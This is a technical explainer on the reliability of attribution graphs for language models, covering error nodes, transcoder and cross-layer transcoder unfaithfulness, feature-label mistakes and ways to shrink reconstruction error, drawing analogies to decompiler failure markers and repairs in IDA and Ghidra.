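A project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to find out what error nodes contribute to one computation. The researchers applied the type of graph that Marks and colleagues developed, in which error nodes have inputs, to Gemma 2 2B, a model with 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. The task was to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb has to agree with "girls" rather than the nearer "assistants".

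They measured performance with a quantity called faithfulness. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the correct form of the verb, calculated as the difference between the two logits. The faithfulness of a partly disabled model $C$ is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $M$ is the intact model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node's value replaced by its average over all the prompts (mean ablation). A faithfulness of 1 means that the disabled model performs as well as $M$, and 0 means that it performs no better than $\varnothing$, which has no information about the specific sentence.

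The formula can give extreme values when the intact model has only a weak preference for the correct answer. If $m(M)$ is 0.6 and $m(\varnothing)$ is 0.5, a circuit with a preference of 1.0 gets a faithfulness of 5. The researchers therefore kept only the 16,433 prompts, out of 50,538, on which the model strongly preferred the correct verb. With this restriction, average faithfulness for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes dropped from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

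In the published graph for this task, the most important error nodes were in the residual stream at the last word before the verb ("hate" in the example). Information about the subject reaches that position at around layer 16, and a feature for a plural subject appears at layer 18. The error nodes in the layers before that were strongly connected to one another. The researchers guessed that these nodes held intermediate steps in computing the plural-subject feature, and that no SAE had picked up these steps because they were not yet features themselves.

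To test this, they ablated the residual-stream error nodes at the last word in every layer but the final two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored selected features to their values in the intact model. If the error nodes mattered only for computing the plural-subject feature in later layers, restoring that feature should have brought faithfulness back to 1.

Restoring one feature was not enough, but restoring about 25 features around layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to roughly 0.75–0.85, depending on the version of the experiment. Restoring features only in layers 16 and 17 had little effect. When the researchers replaced the errors with zeros instead of averages, restoring 100 features in layers 16–19 was enough for full recovery. They found this puzzling because zeros usually disturb a model more than averages do.

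The recovery shows that much of these error nodes' influence passes through a fairly small set of features a few layers later. It is weaker evidence about what the error nodes contain. The restored features probably include the information that the subject is plural, so restoring them nearly gives the model the answer. That would help whether the errors held intermediate steps, ordinary missing features or something else.

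Further ablations showed that the missing information is spread across more than one layer. Ablating the error nodes of a few neighbouring early layers left faithfulness at 0.8 or higher, but ablating a longer stretch, from layer 11 to layer 18, reduced it to about 0.3. Models can sometimes compensate for a damaged component, so the small effect of the shorter ablations does not prove that those nodes were unimportant.

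The error node in layer 24 had the opposite effect to the others. Giving it the value from the sentence with the other verb form slightly favoured the original verb. Influence scores based on absolute values would hide this difference.

### Competing explanations

The researchers' preferred explanation was cross-layer superposition, in which a model can build up one feature over several layers. Because an SAE covers one layer at a time, it might capture the feature only after the last of these layers has contributed, and leave the unfinished versions in the error. If this is right, the error nodes in the earlier layers are parts of a feature that appears later in the graph, not separate concepts.

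A simpler explanation is that the error nodes contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed. The researchers doubted this because about twelve SAEs in a row would have had to miss the same thing. Subject-verb agreement is very common in English, so a feature for it ought to be easy to learn. This argument assumes, as Engels and colleagues do, that SAEs learn common features first. But a common feature could still have too small an effect on the activation to be worth including, in which case every SAE might leave it out for the same reason.

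Removing these error nodes almost destroyed the model's ability to choose the verb. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the errors contain redundant features, left over from earlier in training, that do a similar job to the ones in the dictionary. Removing such backups should do little harm while the main features still work.

Finally, the contents of the errors might not matter. Without its error term, an activation is slightly different from anything the model normally produces, and later layers might fail for that reason alone. This would explain why ablation is so harmful, and it fits with the idea that part of the error comes from the SAE itself. But it does not explain why the model shifted toward the other verb form when the researchers took the error nodes' values from a sentence that needed that form. The error nodes must therefore contain some information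 about the particular sentence. Both effects could be present at once. Separating the linear part of the error from the nonlinear part might have helped to tell them apart, but the researchers had not done this.

They planned to test cross-layer superposition with crosscoders, sparse networks that learn one set of features across several layers. A crosscoder might represent the unfinished and finished versions of a feature as one feature. But many features in their crosscoders never activated, and they did not get as far as running the test. CLT features can also write to several layers, so a CLT might capture some of this distributed computation, but the SAE experiments do not show how much.

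### Reading specific facts out of the error

Another approach is to look for specific information in the error term. The same project used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact from a vector of activations. The test sentences were statements by "Alice" or "Bob" about which country a city is in, some true and some false. The researchers trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction, on its error term and on the complete activation.

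They expected the error to be especially rich in combinations of facts, such as whether exactly one of "Alice is speaking" and "the statement is true" holds. A model could represent a huge number of such combinations, each too rare and too weak for an SAE to learn. The probes did recover these combinations better from the error than from the reconstruction. But they also recovered simple facts better from the error than from the reconstruction, or even from the complete activation. That was suspicious, because the complete activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the error.

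The training method was the likely cause. The first probes used an optimizer with its default settings, and their results were probably sensitive to the length of the error vectors, which are only about half as long as the others. With standard logistic regression, every probe improved, and those trained on the complete activation performed best.

A probe could still read facts from the error term, but this does not mean that the model does too. In one experiment, the researchers used the directions found by the first set of truth probes to push the model toward or away from answering "True". The direction from the error term had a weaker effect on the answer.

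## What can be wrong in an attribution graph without showing in an error node?

Error nodes record one kind of failure, a difference between an MLP's true output and its reconstruction. If a transcoder reconstructed every output perfectly, its graphs would show no error, but they could still be incomplete or wrong, just as decompiled C without warnings can be.

### Why the model attended where it did

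The local replacement model reuses the original model's attention patterns, so its graph shows which information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission makes the graph essentially useless.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked in what year World War II ended and was offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces its answer, B, to the token "B" in the question and to a feature that is active on the text after it. These edges may well be accurate, since the model did copy the letter from that option. But they don't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, which depended on the attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that selected option B.

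The replacement score does not show this gap, because a direct path from a token to the output does not pass through any error node and so counts as fully explained.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later recovered part of the missing step. A head's attention score for two positions is

$$s = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that receives information, $x_k$ is the residual stream at the position it might come from, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. Kamath and colleagues wrote both vectors as sums of SAE features, a bias and an error, and multiplied out the product. Each term then shows how much one pair of components, such as two features, contributes to the score.

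For the World War II question, the researchers found that the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features on option B. These heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. The researchers could not find out how the model computes the "correct answer" features, because error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens, but the new method had exposed part of a gap that did not show before.

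The method has drawbacks. To follow individual heads, it uses SAEs instead of transcoders, so effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear. It also explains the score for each position separately, although positions compete for a head's attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, still describes tools for explaining attention as lacking and proposes another approach.

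### Features that matter because they are inactive

By default, an attribution graph shows only active features, but sometimes a model gives an answer because a feature is inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and questions suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off. An inactive feature adds nothing to the reconstruction, so omitting it from the graph causes no error.

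Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and the made-up Michael Batkin. Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph, but they must first find it among tens of millions.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often a small change activates inactive features. Li used SAEs that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. For Pythia-70M, they keep 16 of 32,768. Suppose the 16th-highest score is 1.00 and the 17th is 0.99. If removing an earlier feature raises the 17th feature's score to 1.01, its activation jumps from 0 to 1.01 and the 16th feature's drops from 1.00 to 0. A standard graph misses both changes because it assumes that the same 16 features stay active.

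Across five pairs of SAEs, removing one feature changed the selection at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. When Li recalculated the selection after each predicted change, the median error for the main pair fell from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

However, the standard graph better predicted how the model's preference between two verb forms would change. The features that entered or left the selection implied a larger change than actually happened inside the model. Many of these jumps therefore seem to be side effects of the SAE's cutoff. Li tested the effect on the output for only one task in a very small model, so this doesn't show that inactive features are harmless in general.

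### Correct activations with the wrong label

A graph is also only as informative as its feature labels. Ameisen and colleagues could check some labels thoroughly when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers from 0 to 99. There are only 10,000 such problems, so they could plot exactly which ones activated each feature.

The plots exposed many mistakes in the labels the researchers had chosen from examples of ordinary text. One feature was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They had labeled it as representing sums ending in 5, because such a sum always came next. The two descriptions differ for a problem like 17 + 28, whose sum also ends in 5 although neither number ends in 6 or 9. With the wrong label, a reader would think the model had already reached a general result when it was still at an intermediate step. The feature's activation was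 correct, so no error node could reveal the mistake.

Most features respond to text that is much harder to list exhaustively than sums are. The researchers expect worse mistakes there, for example with the many slightly different features related to refusal. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a label like "say 'during'" is too broad for any one of these features.

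*Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes common automatic tests of labels. In one, a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the test checks whether they activate the feature, which catches labels that are too broad. Another checks whether the label matches texts known to activate the feature, which catches labels that are too narrow. The mistaken addition label would probably pass the second test, since every problem that activates the feature has a sum ending in 5.

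*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels that failed the first test. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that description did not activate it. Another feature had the label "third-person singular verbs", but it really responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

### Two steps rewritten as one

Even with correct labels, the features can reach the right result in a different way from the model. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this on a tiny network whose weights they set by hand. The network has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and works out whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first MLP layer has four neurons:

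$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $a=1$ and $b=-1$, then $e=1$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The second layer has a single neuron, which combines these results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

It is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

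The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure toward sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features did all the work. Four of them each recognized one of the four inputs for which the answer is 1, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. A feature like

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

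could do this for $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$, $d=-1$, because $a-b+c-d$ is 4 for that input and at most 2 for all others.

An attribution graph based on this CLT would connect the inputs to the answer through first-layer features alone. It would have no reconstruction error, so its replacement and completeness scores would both be 1. But the graph would be wrong about the middle of the network. Setting $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to zero before the second layer makes the real network's answer 0 for every input, whereas in the graph the answer does not depend on them. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network found the correct two steps.

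The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. The penalty on each feature depends on the combined length of all the vectors it writes. Suppose that a feature with an activation of 1 writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, and that the constant $c$ in the penalty is also 1. The penalty is then $\tanh(1)$, or about 0.76. If the feature also writes a vector of length 1 to a second layer, the combined length is $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty rises only to 0.89. A separate feature in the second layer would add another 0.76. In a CLT with a fixed number of active features, a feature that writes to both layers still counts as one.

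Commenters on an online write-up of this work questioned how much the shortcut matters. One wanted to see inputs for which the CLT and the network give different answers, and cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Such inputs are easy to find for features like the one above. With $a=1.5$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the network gives $e=1.5$ and $i=0.5$, while all four features of this form stay at 0. Lange liked the idea of this test but did not equate faithfulness with correct predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Two models could multiply any two numbers correctly and still use different methods.

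Another commenter thought a one-layer CLT could be faithful here, since one MLP layer can compute the whole function. Lange replied that the real circuit has two steps, and that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task. The example supports Lange on this point, because the one-step graph wrongly predicts the effect of an intervention even for familiar inputs.

### Evidence from language models

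In a real language model, nobody knows the true circuit, so the evidence is less direct. Lange and colleagues trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the top prediction came from CLT features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, contributions were spread over all the layers.

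The researchers' theory predicts this, but the CLT and the transcoders for Gemma 2 2B came from different developers, so other differences in training may have affected the result. Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base used the most features in the middle layers, not the first. A commenter who had trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with a separate penalty for each layer's output saw little difference in how active features were distributed. The lower penalty for combined outputs may therefore not be the main cause of an uneven distribution.

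Lange and colleagues also compared graphs of Gemma 2 2B completing a passage from the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling" instead. The CLT graph had no equivalent features and suggested that the model had memorized the passage.

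A commenter thought that the CLT might just have missed a feature in this case. Lange answered that the training objective encourages CLTs to miss such features, and that more case studies were under way. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right about the licence and the per-layer transcoders wrong. The suppression experiment makes this less likely, though it does not show how the model normally uses those features.

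Ameisen and colleagues noticed a similar discrepancy in their graphs. For a prompt about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoder graphs show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but CLT graphs do not.

### Memorized examples and copied neurons

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too, using a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. A transcoder normally learned the correct rule, with one feature for positive values and one for negative values at each position. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now learned a special feature for this example, because using one feature is sparser than using three, even though the network treats the example like any other.

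A layer's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, can reveal the difference. For the repeated example, increasing the first number should affect only the first output, but the special feature makes it affect all three. Olah added a training penalty for mismatched Jacobians, which removed the special feature.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of real MLPs and their transcoders. They measured how well two matrices $A$ and $B$ align as

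$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert},$$

which is 1 if the matrices are identical apart from their scale. For transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was only about 0.3.

Nearly all of this alignment came from neuron features, which are transcoder features whose encoder and decoder closely match a single neuron in the MLP. They reached about 0.3 on their own, compared with about 0.05 for all other features combined. In late layers, neuron features accounted for more than half of all feature activations, although they were a small part of the dictionary.

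Many of the other features appear to depend on the transcoder's random starting values. When the researchers trained two transcoders that differed only in those values, most features in one had no close match in the other. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a match, and nearly half of those were neuron features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's neuron-based replacement for the MLP had a larger reconstruction error than transcoders but a lower KL divergence from the original model. This result depended on a trained correction, without which the neurons reconstructed the MLP's output worse than a constant average would. Further corrections reduced the reconstruction error but not the divergence, so a smaller error node does not guarantee a better account of the model's behaviour. However, attribution graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than those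 built from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders with a similar number of active units, so which method looks better depends on whether it is measured by KL divergence or replacement score.

An alignment of 0.3 does not mean that 70% of a transcoder's features are wrong. Olah expects even good transcoders to match imperfectly, because a neuron that helps represent several concepts adds small effects to the Jacobian that are unrelated to the active one. Transcoders also did better than single neurons when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons.

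Most of these results concern per-layer transcoders. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers matched individual neurons less well. The researchers consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly represents a computation spread across several layers might not resemble any single neuron.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

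In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

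In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance.

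Explaining 71% of the variance means an FVU of 29%, which is close to the figures for the CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base. The experiment shows that an SAE with a reconstruction error of this size can miss most of the true features. Because it used SAEs and artificial data, it does not show what share of those CLTs' features is wrong.

The researchers also trained SAEs on real language models. They either fixed the directions that features write to at random values or let them change only a little from random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as normal ones on automatic tests of interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72).

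The second restriction still left the directions room to learn something real, because they could move until their cosine similarity with the starting point fell to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. Even so, high scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

### What perturbation tests confirm

Experiments on the original model provide better evidence for attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues measured, again on 20 prompts, how much removing each feature changed later features, besides testing influence on the output. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. In the examples they plotted, few pairs of features had a strong influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

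Part of this agreement is almost automatic because, with attention frozen in these experiments, removing a feature also removes its direct linear contribution to later features. The stronger test is whether the effects continue from one feature to a second and then to a third. Frozen attention also prevents the experiments from showing whether a feature affects where the model attends.

In a broader test, the researchers made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 40%. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but seemed to agree slightly less well with the original model in this test. Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs, so the test gives no evidence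 that the shortcuts Lange and colleagues describe make CLTs less faithful overall.

These results support using a graph to predict roughly which features affect which others, especially over a few layers. They give less support for relying on long chains or exact numbers. Experiments on particular circuits usually changed whole groups of features at once, often by more than switching them off would, and used the layer where the effect was largest.

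The attribution graph for the addition problem 36 + 59 correctly shows separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the path for the last digit weakened while the other stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

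## Can a marked region be repaired?

An analyst can often repair a marked region of decompiled code by supplying one fact that the decompiler could not work out. The decompiler then repeats its analysis with that fact. Error nodes are harder to shrink, because researchers usually have to train better features or accept a longer explanation.

### Specifying a jump table by hand

If IDA does not recognize a jump table, the analyst can describe it. Hex-Rays' *Igor’s tip of the week #53* does this for a piece of firmware. The compiler had moved the check on the switch variable into a separate function, so the code matched none of IDA's patterns. In simplified form, the jump looks like this:

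```
ADR   X9, table            ; address of the table
ADR   X10, base            ; address to count from
LDRB  W11, [X9,X8]         ; load byte number X8 of the table
ADD   X10, X10, X11,LSL#2  ; multiply it by 4 and add the base
BR    X10                  ; jump there
```

A table entry of 5, for example, leads to the code 20 bytes after `base`. The analyst can read from these lines where the table is, how to turn an entry into an address, and which register selects the entry (`X8`). The number of entries comes from the separate function, which allows values up to 7, so there are eight. Once the analyst enters these facts in a dialog, IDA labels the switch and adds the newly reachable code to the function.

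The setting for the lowest value is optional and easy to overlook. The program subtracts 1 from the original value before it looks up the entry, so the labels run from 0 to 7 unless the analyst enters 1 as the lowest value. Those labels are right for `X8` but not for the original value.

In Ghidra, the repair takes more steps. In the training slides' example, the analyst marks a table as an array of ten addresses, which makes Ghidra disassemble the code at each one. The analyst then links the jump to those addresses, re-creates the function so that it includes the new code, and runs a script called `SwitchOverride.java`. For the invented function `adjust` from earlier, supplying the missing fact that the table at `00402000` has four entries should restore all four cases and the parameter `amount`, and remove both warnings and the false function call.

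### Correcting a function's type

When Hex-Rays reports `call analysis failed`, the usual remedy is to go to the called function, press Y and enter the correct type.

Deleting a wrong type is sometimes enough to repair a marked region. In one Hex-Rays example, a function takes four arguments, but IDA had recorded only one, a structure located among the function's local variables, which is the wrong place for an argument. Without the recorded type, the decompiler guesses the arguments from the code and should find all four. If the guess also fails, the analyst can look at the instructions around the call to see what the program passes.

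If the decompiler cannot determine the arguments of an indirect call, the analyst can point the call to a function of the right type, even if the program calls a different one. The analyst cannot correct the target's type instead, because an indirect call has no fixed target.

Decompiled code can still be wrong after an error message disappears. In Hex-Rays' *Igor's tip of the week #151*, IDA has the wrong layout for a function's stack memory. Re-creating the function fixes the layout, and the function decompiles. But some of the code is still wrong because the function's type contains an argument that IDA had detected incorrectly, so the analyst has to delete that type as well.

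### Turning inline assembly into a named call

For the PowerPC function that stores values in special registers, the decompiler printed five instructions as inline assembly. With the command "Decompile as call", the analyst tells Hex-Rays which registers each instruction reads and writes. This is the entry for the first one:

```c
void __usercall mtsgpr0(unsigned int value<r29>);
```

It describes the instruction as a function that takes one value from register `r29` and returns nothing. After similar entries for the other four, the last three of the five instructions appear as two ordinary lines of C:

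```c
mtsgpr2(v1);
mtsgpr3(mftb());
```

The assembly blocks and the temporary variables that connected them to the C code are gone. Readers can now easily see that the result of `mftb` goes straight into the last special register. The variable `v1`, which holds the return address, is still orange. Adding a sixth entry for the instruction that reads this address, describing the instruction as a function that returns the address, fixes this too.

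The decompiler does not check these entries against the processor manual. Hex-Rays' example misspells `mtsprg0`, and the misspelled name appears in the output. A wrong register would be more serious, because the C code would show the wrong value going into the call, and the inline assembly that might have prompted a reader to check would be gone.

### One correction can affect many places

Marking `loopForever` as a function that never returns removed two disassembly errors at once. In another exercise in the Ghidra slides, a program should add two numbers and print the sum, but it decompiles incorrectly because two helper functions, `adjustStack` and `restoreStack`, move the stack pointer in a way Ghidra's analysis does not account for. When the analyst marks both as inline, Ghidra inserts their code into the main function, so it can track the stack pointer and decompile the function correctly.

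A correction can also cover a whole class of instructions. For the "Hello World!" program, the missing fact is that system call number 1 on this system is `write`. Ghidra includes a script that applies a list of these numbers and their names to every Linux system call in a program.

Wrong information spreads in the same way. One Ghidra analysis works out function signatures from the calls between functions and saves them for the whole program. The slides warn that running it before fixing other problems can spread bad information everywhere.

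### Why no single fact removes an error node

In each of these repairs, the decompiler already had the rules it needed but lacked one piece of information. A transcoder has already finished computing its reconstruction, so it has no similar step left to complete. Its error term combines everything it missed or measured wrongly.

Suppose an error term is the sum of ten missing features of equal strength, at right angles to one another. If a researcher identifies one and adds it to the dictionary, the squared length of the error falls by 10% and its length by only about 5%. The error on another prompt may consist of entirely different features.

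Researchers can partly explain an error using earlier parts of the model. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error of one SAE in Gemma 2 9B from the reconstructions of SAEs on the components that feed into its layer. Those reconstructions predicted only 6–10% of the variance in the error.

Another approach is to keep the dictionary and choose better activations for a single input. An SAE's encoder computes all its activations in one quick step, and the result isn't always the best choice. Matching pursuit is slower and adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that best fits what is still unexplained. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a version of this method made the error vectors 15–25% shorter with the same number of active features. On larger SAEs, Engels and colleagues got a smaller benefit from a related method, which reduced FVU by 3–5% and left the nonlinear part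 of the error almost unchanged. On artificial data, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found that the gains were much smaller when the SAE's dictionary matched the true features poorly.

This method is harder to justify for attribution graphs. If researchers chose a transcoder's activations from the MLP's true output, the features would describe that output without explaining how the model computed it. The edges would also no longer account for a feature's activation, because that activation would not follow from the inputs shown in the graph.

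### The cost of larger dictionaries

Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs of different sizes on Qwen3-8B-Base and found that FVU follows a power law in the number of features per layer, $m$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16}.$$

To halve FVU, the new size $m'$ must satisfy

$$\left(\frac{m'}{m}\right)^{-0.16} = \frac12, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{m'}{m} = 2^{1/0.16} = 2^{6.25} \approx 76.$$

Their largest CLTs have 32,768 features in each of 36 layers, or about 1.2 million. A CLT 76 times as large would have about 90 million features, three times as many as the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

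The number of parameters is a bigger obstacle. Because CLT features also write to later layers, a 36-layer model needs $36 \times 37/2 = 666$ decoder matrices. The residual stream of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the existing decoder contains

$$666 \times 4{,}096 \times 32{,}768 \approx 89 \text{ billion}$$

parameters, about eleven times as many as the language model it explains. The larger one would have nearly 7 trillion. Zhuo and colleagues write that computing costs already kept them from training larger CLTs.

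The factor of 76 is also very uncertain. The researchers fitted the power law to sizes from $2^{13}$ to $2^{15}$ features per layer, only two doublings, and the calculation extrapolates it by more than six. Over that distance, small changes in the exponent change the factor a lot. An exponent of 0.14 would give about 140, and 0.18 would give about 47.

A more basic problem is that the trend may level off. Engels and colleagues found evidence of a nonlinear error that larger dictionaries hardly reduce in the middle layers, and they cite earlier work in which a power law plus a constant best fit SAE error. Suppose that 10 percentage points of a 27% FVU were a constant error that more features could not remove. To reach 13.5%, the other 17 points would have to shrink to 3.5. If the curve started with the same slope as Zhuo and colleagues' curve, this would take about 500 times as many features.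 If the constant were 13.5 points or more, no dictionary would be large enough. These figures only illustrate the risk, since nobody has measured such a constant for these CLTs.

Many of the extra features might not be reliable either. When Shabalin and Piotrowski enlarged a transcoder from about 32,000 features to a million, the number of features that reappeared in a second training run rose only from 9,800 to 22,000.

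### More active features, or the same number in better places

Researchers can also let more features be active at once. Zhuo and colleagues varied the number of active features per layer from 5 to 20 and found that FVU is proportional to that number to the power −0.13, so doubling the number reduces FVU by about 9%. Halving FVU this way would take about 207 times as many active features, or roughly 75,000 per token instead of 360. The graph for a 20-token prompt would then have about 1.5 million features before pruning.

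Activating more features may reduce errors that larger dictionaries do not remove. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part of the error shrank when SAEs used more features per token.

Moving features between layers is much less demanding. Zhuo and colleagues' shared budget lowered the average FVU by only about 0.6 percentage points, but reduced the share of influence from error nodes by about a tenth, without any additional active features. FVU fell by up to 2.0 points in the first 27 layers and rose by up to 2.2 points in the last nine, so a researcher studying those last layers might prefer the fixed budget.

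### Training on the domain of interest

A general-purpose SAE dictionary has to cover every subject, so it may lack detail on the one a researcher cares about. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than general-purpose ones. The medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear, while the examples from a general-purpose SAE included features for the word "often" and for "a" and "an". Part of the improvement may come from the uniform layout of the exam questions that made up most of the training data.

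Retraining the whole dictionary isn't always necessary. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, left the original SAE unchanged and trained a small second one to reconstruct its error on texts from one domain. The second SAE had 1,024 features, of which about five were active per token, and its output was simply added to the first one's. For an SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B, the unexplained share of the variance fell as follows:

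| Domain | Original SAE | With the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 42.9% | 28.4% |
| Russian texts | 54.5% | 27.5% |
| UN debates | 30.7% | 22.6% |

The model's predictions from the reconstructed activations also improved. For Russian, halving the error took about a thousand new features, far fewer than the scaling law for general dictionaries would suggest. The original SAE was trained on educational web pages, mostly in English, so it probably lacked many features useful for Russian.

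The repair works only for the chosen domain. On general texts, the second SAE changed the results by less than 1%. The main alternative, retraining the original SAE on the new domain, worked better on UN debates, leaving 15% of the variance unexplained, but it raised the unexplained share on general texts from 28% to 48.5%. Adding a second SAE avoids this damage, and researchers can add several at once. With the SAEs for all three domains added, the unexplained share was 23.0% on UN debates and 28.5% on general texts.

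*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a similar method without limiting it to one domain. It trains a series of SAEs, each on the error left by the previous one. The SAEs must also run in sequence, which makes them slower to use.

These experiments used SAEs, not CLTs, and did not measure replacement scores. In principle, researchers could do the same for a prompt like the garbled request for a password-stealing macro by training extra features on text with scrambled spelling. But they would need a lot of such text. Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens for each domain.

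### Keeping the neurons

A graph that includes all the model's own neurons has no reconstruction error, but it is not sparse. For Qwen3-8B, which has 12,288 neurons in each layer, such a graph would have about 442,000 nodes per token. To make it readable, researchers have to remove most of the neurons, and the removed ones count as errors again.

The number of neurons an explanation needs depends on how they are chosen. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes earlier results on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, where about 100 SAE features explained most of the model's behaviour but about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a different method to estimate each neuron's effect and found that about 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour on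 a standard test of this task. They also found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as getting from a city to its state. Their method avoids the main drawback of the other options, which is that they require training.

However, controlling a behaviour is a weaker result than accounting for all the influence on an output. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, neurons had worse replacement scores than the Gemma Scope transcoders, but not worse than transcoders with a fixed number of active features.

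One practical advantage of a neuron graph with a low score is that a researcher can add back the most influential missing neurons without training anything, because their activations are known. Many of these neurons will be hard to interpret, especially when they are weakly active.

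## How well do markers and error nodes tell a reader where to doubt?

Checking an explanation takes time. An analyst who distrusts a decompiled function has to read the machine code, and a researcher who distrusts an edge in an attribution graph has to run an experiment on the model. Failure markers and error nodes are good warnings if they direct this effort to where the explanation is wrong.

Two numbers describe how well a warning does this. Precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong items that the warning flags:

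$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{wrong and flagged}}{\text{all flagged}}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\text{wrong and flagged}}{\text{all wrong}}.$$

### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose an attribution graph has 200 edges. A researcher flags the 50 edges that lead into features getting more than 30% of their input from error nodes. The researcher then tests all 200 by removing each edge's source feature in the original model and checking whether the target feature changes as the graph predicts.

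| | Fails the test | Passes the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

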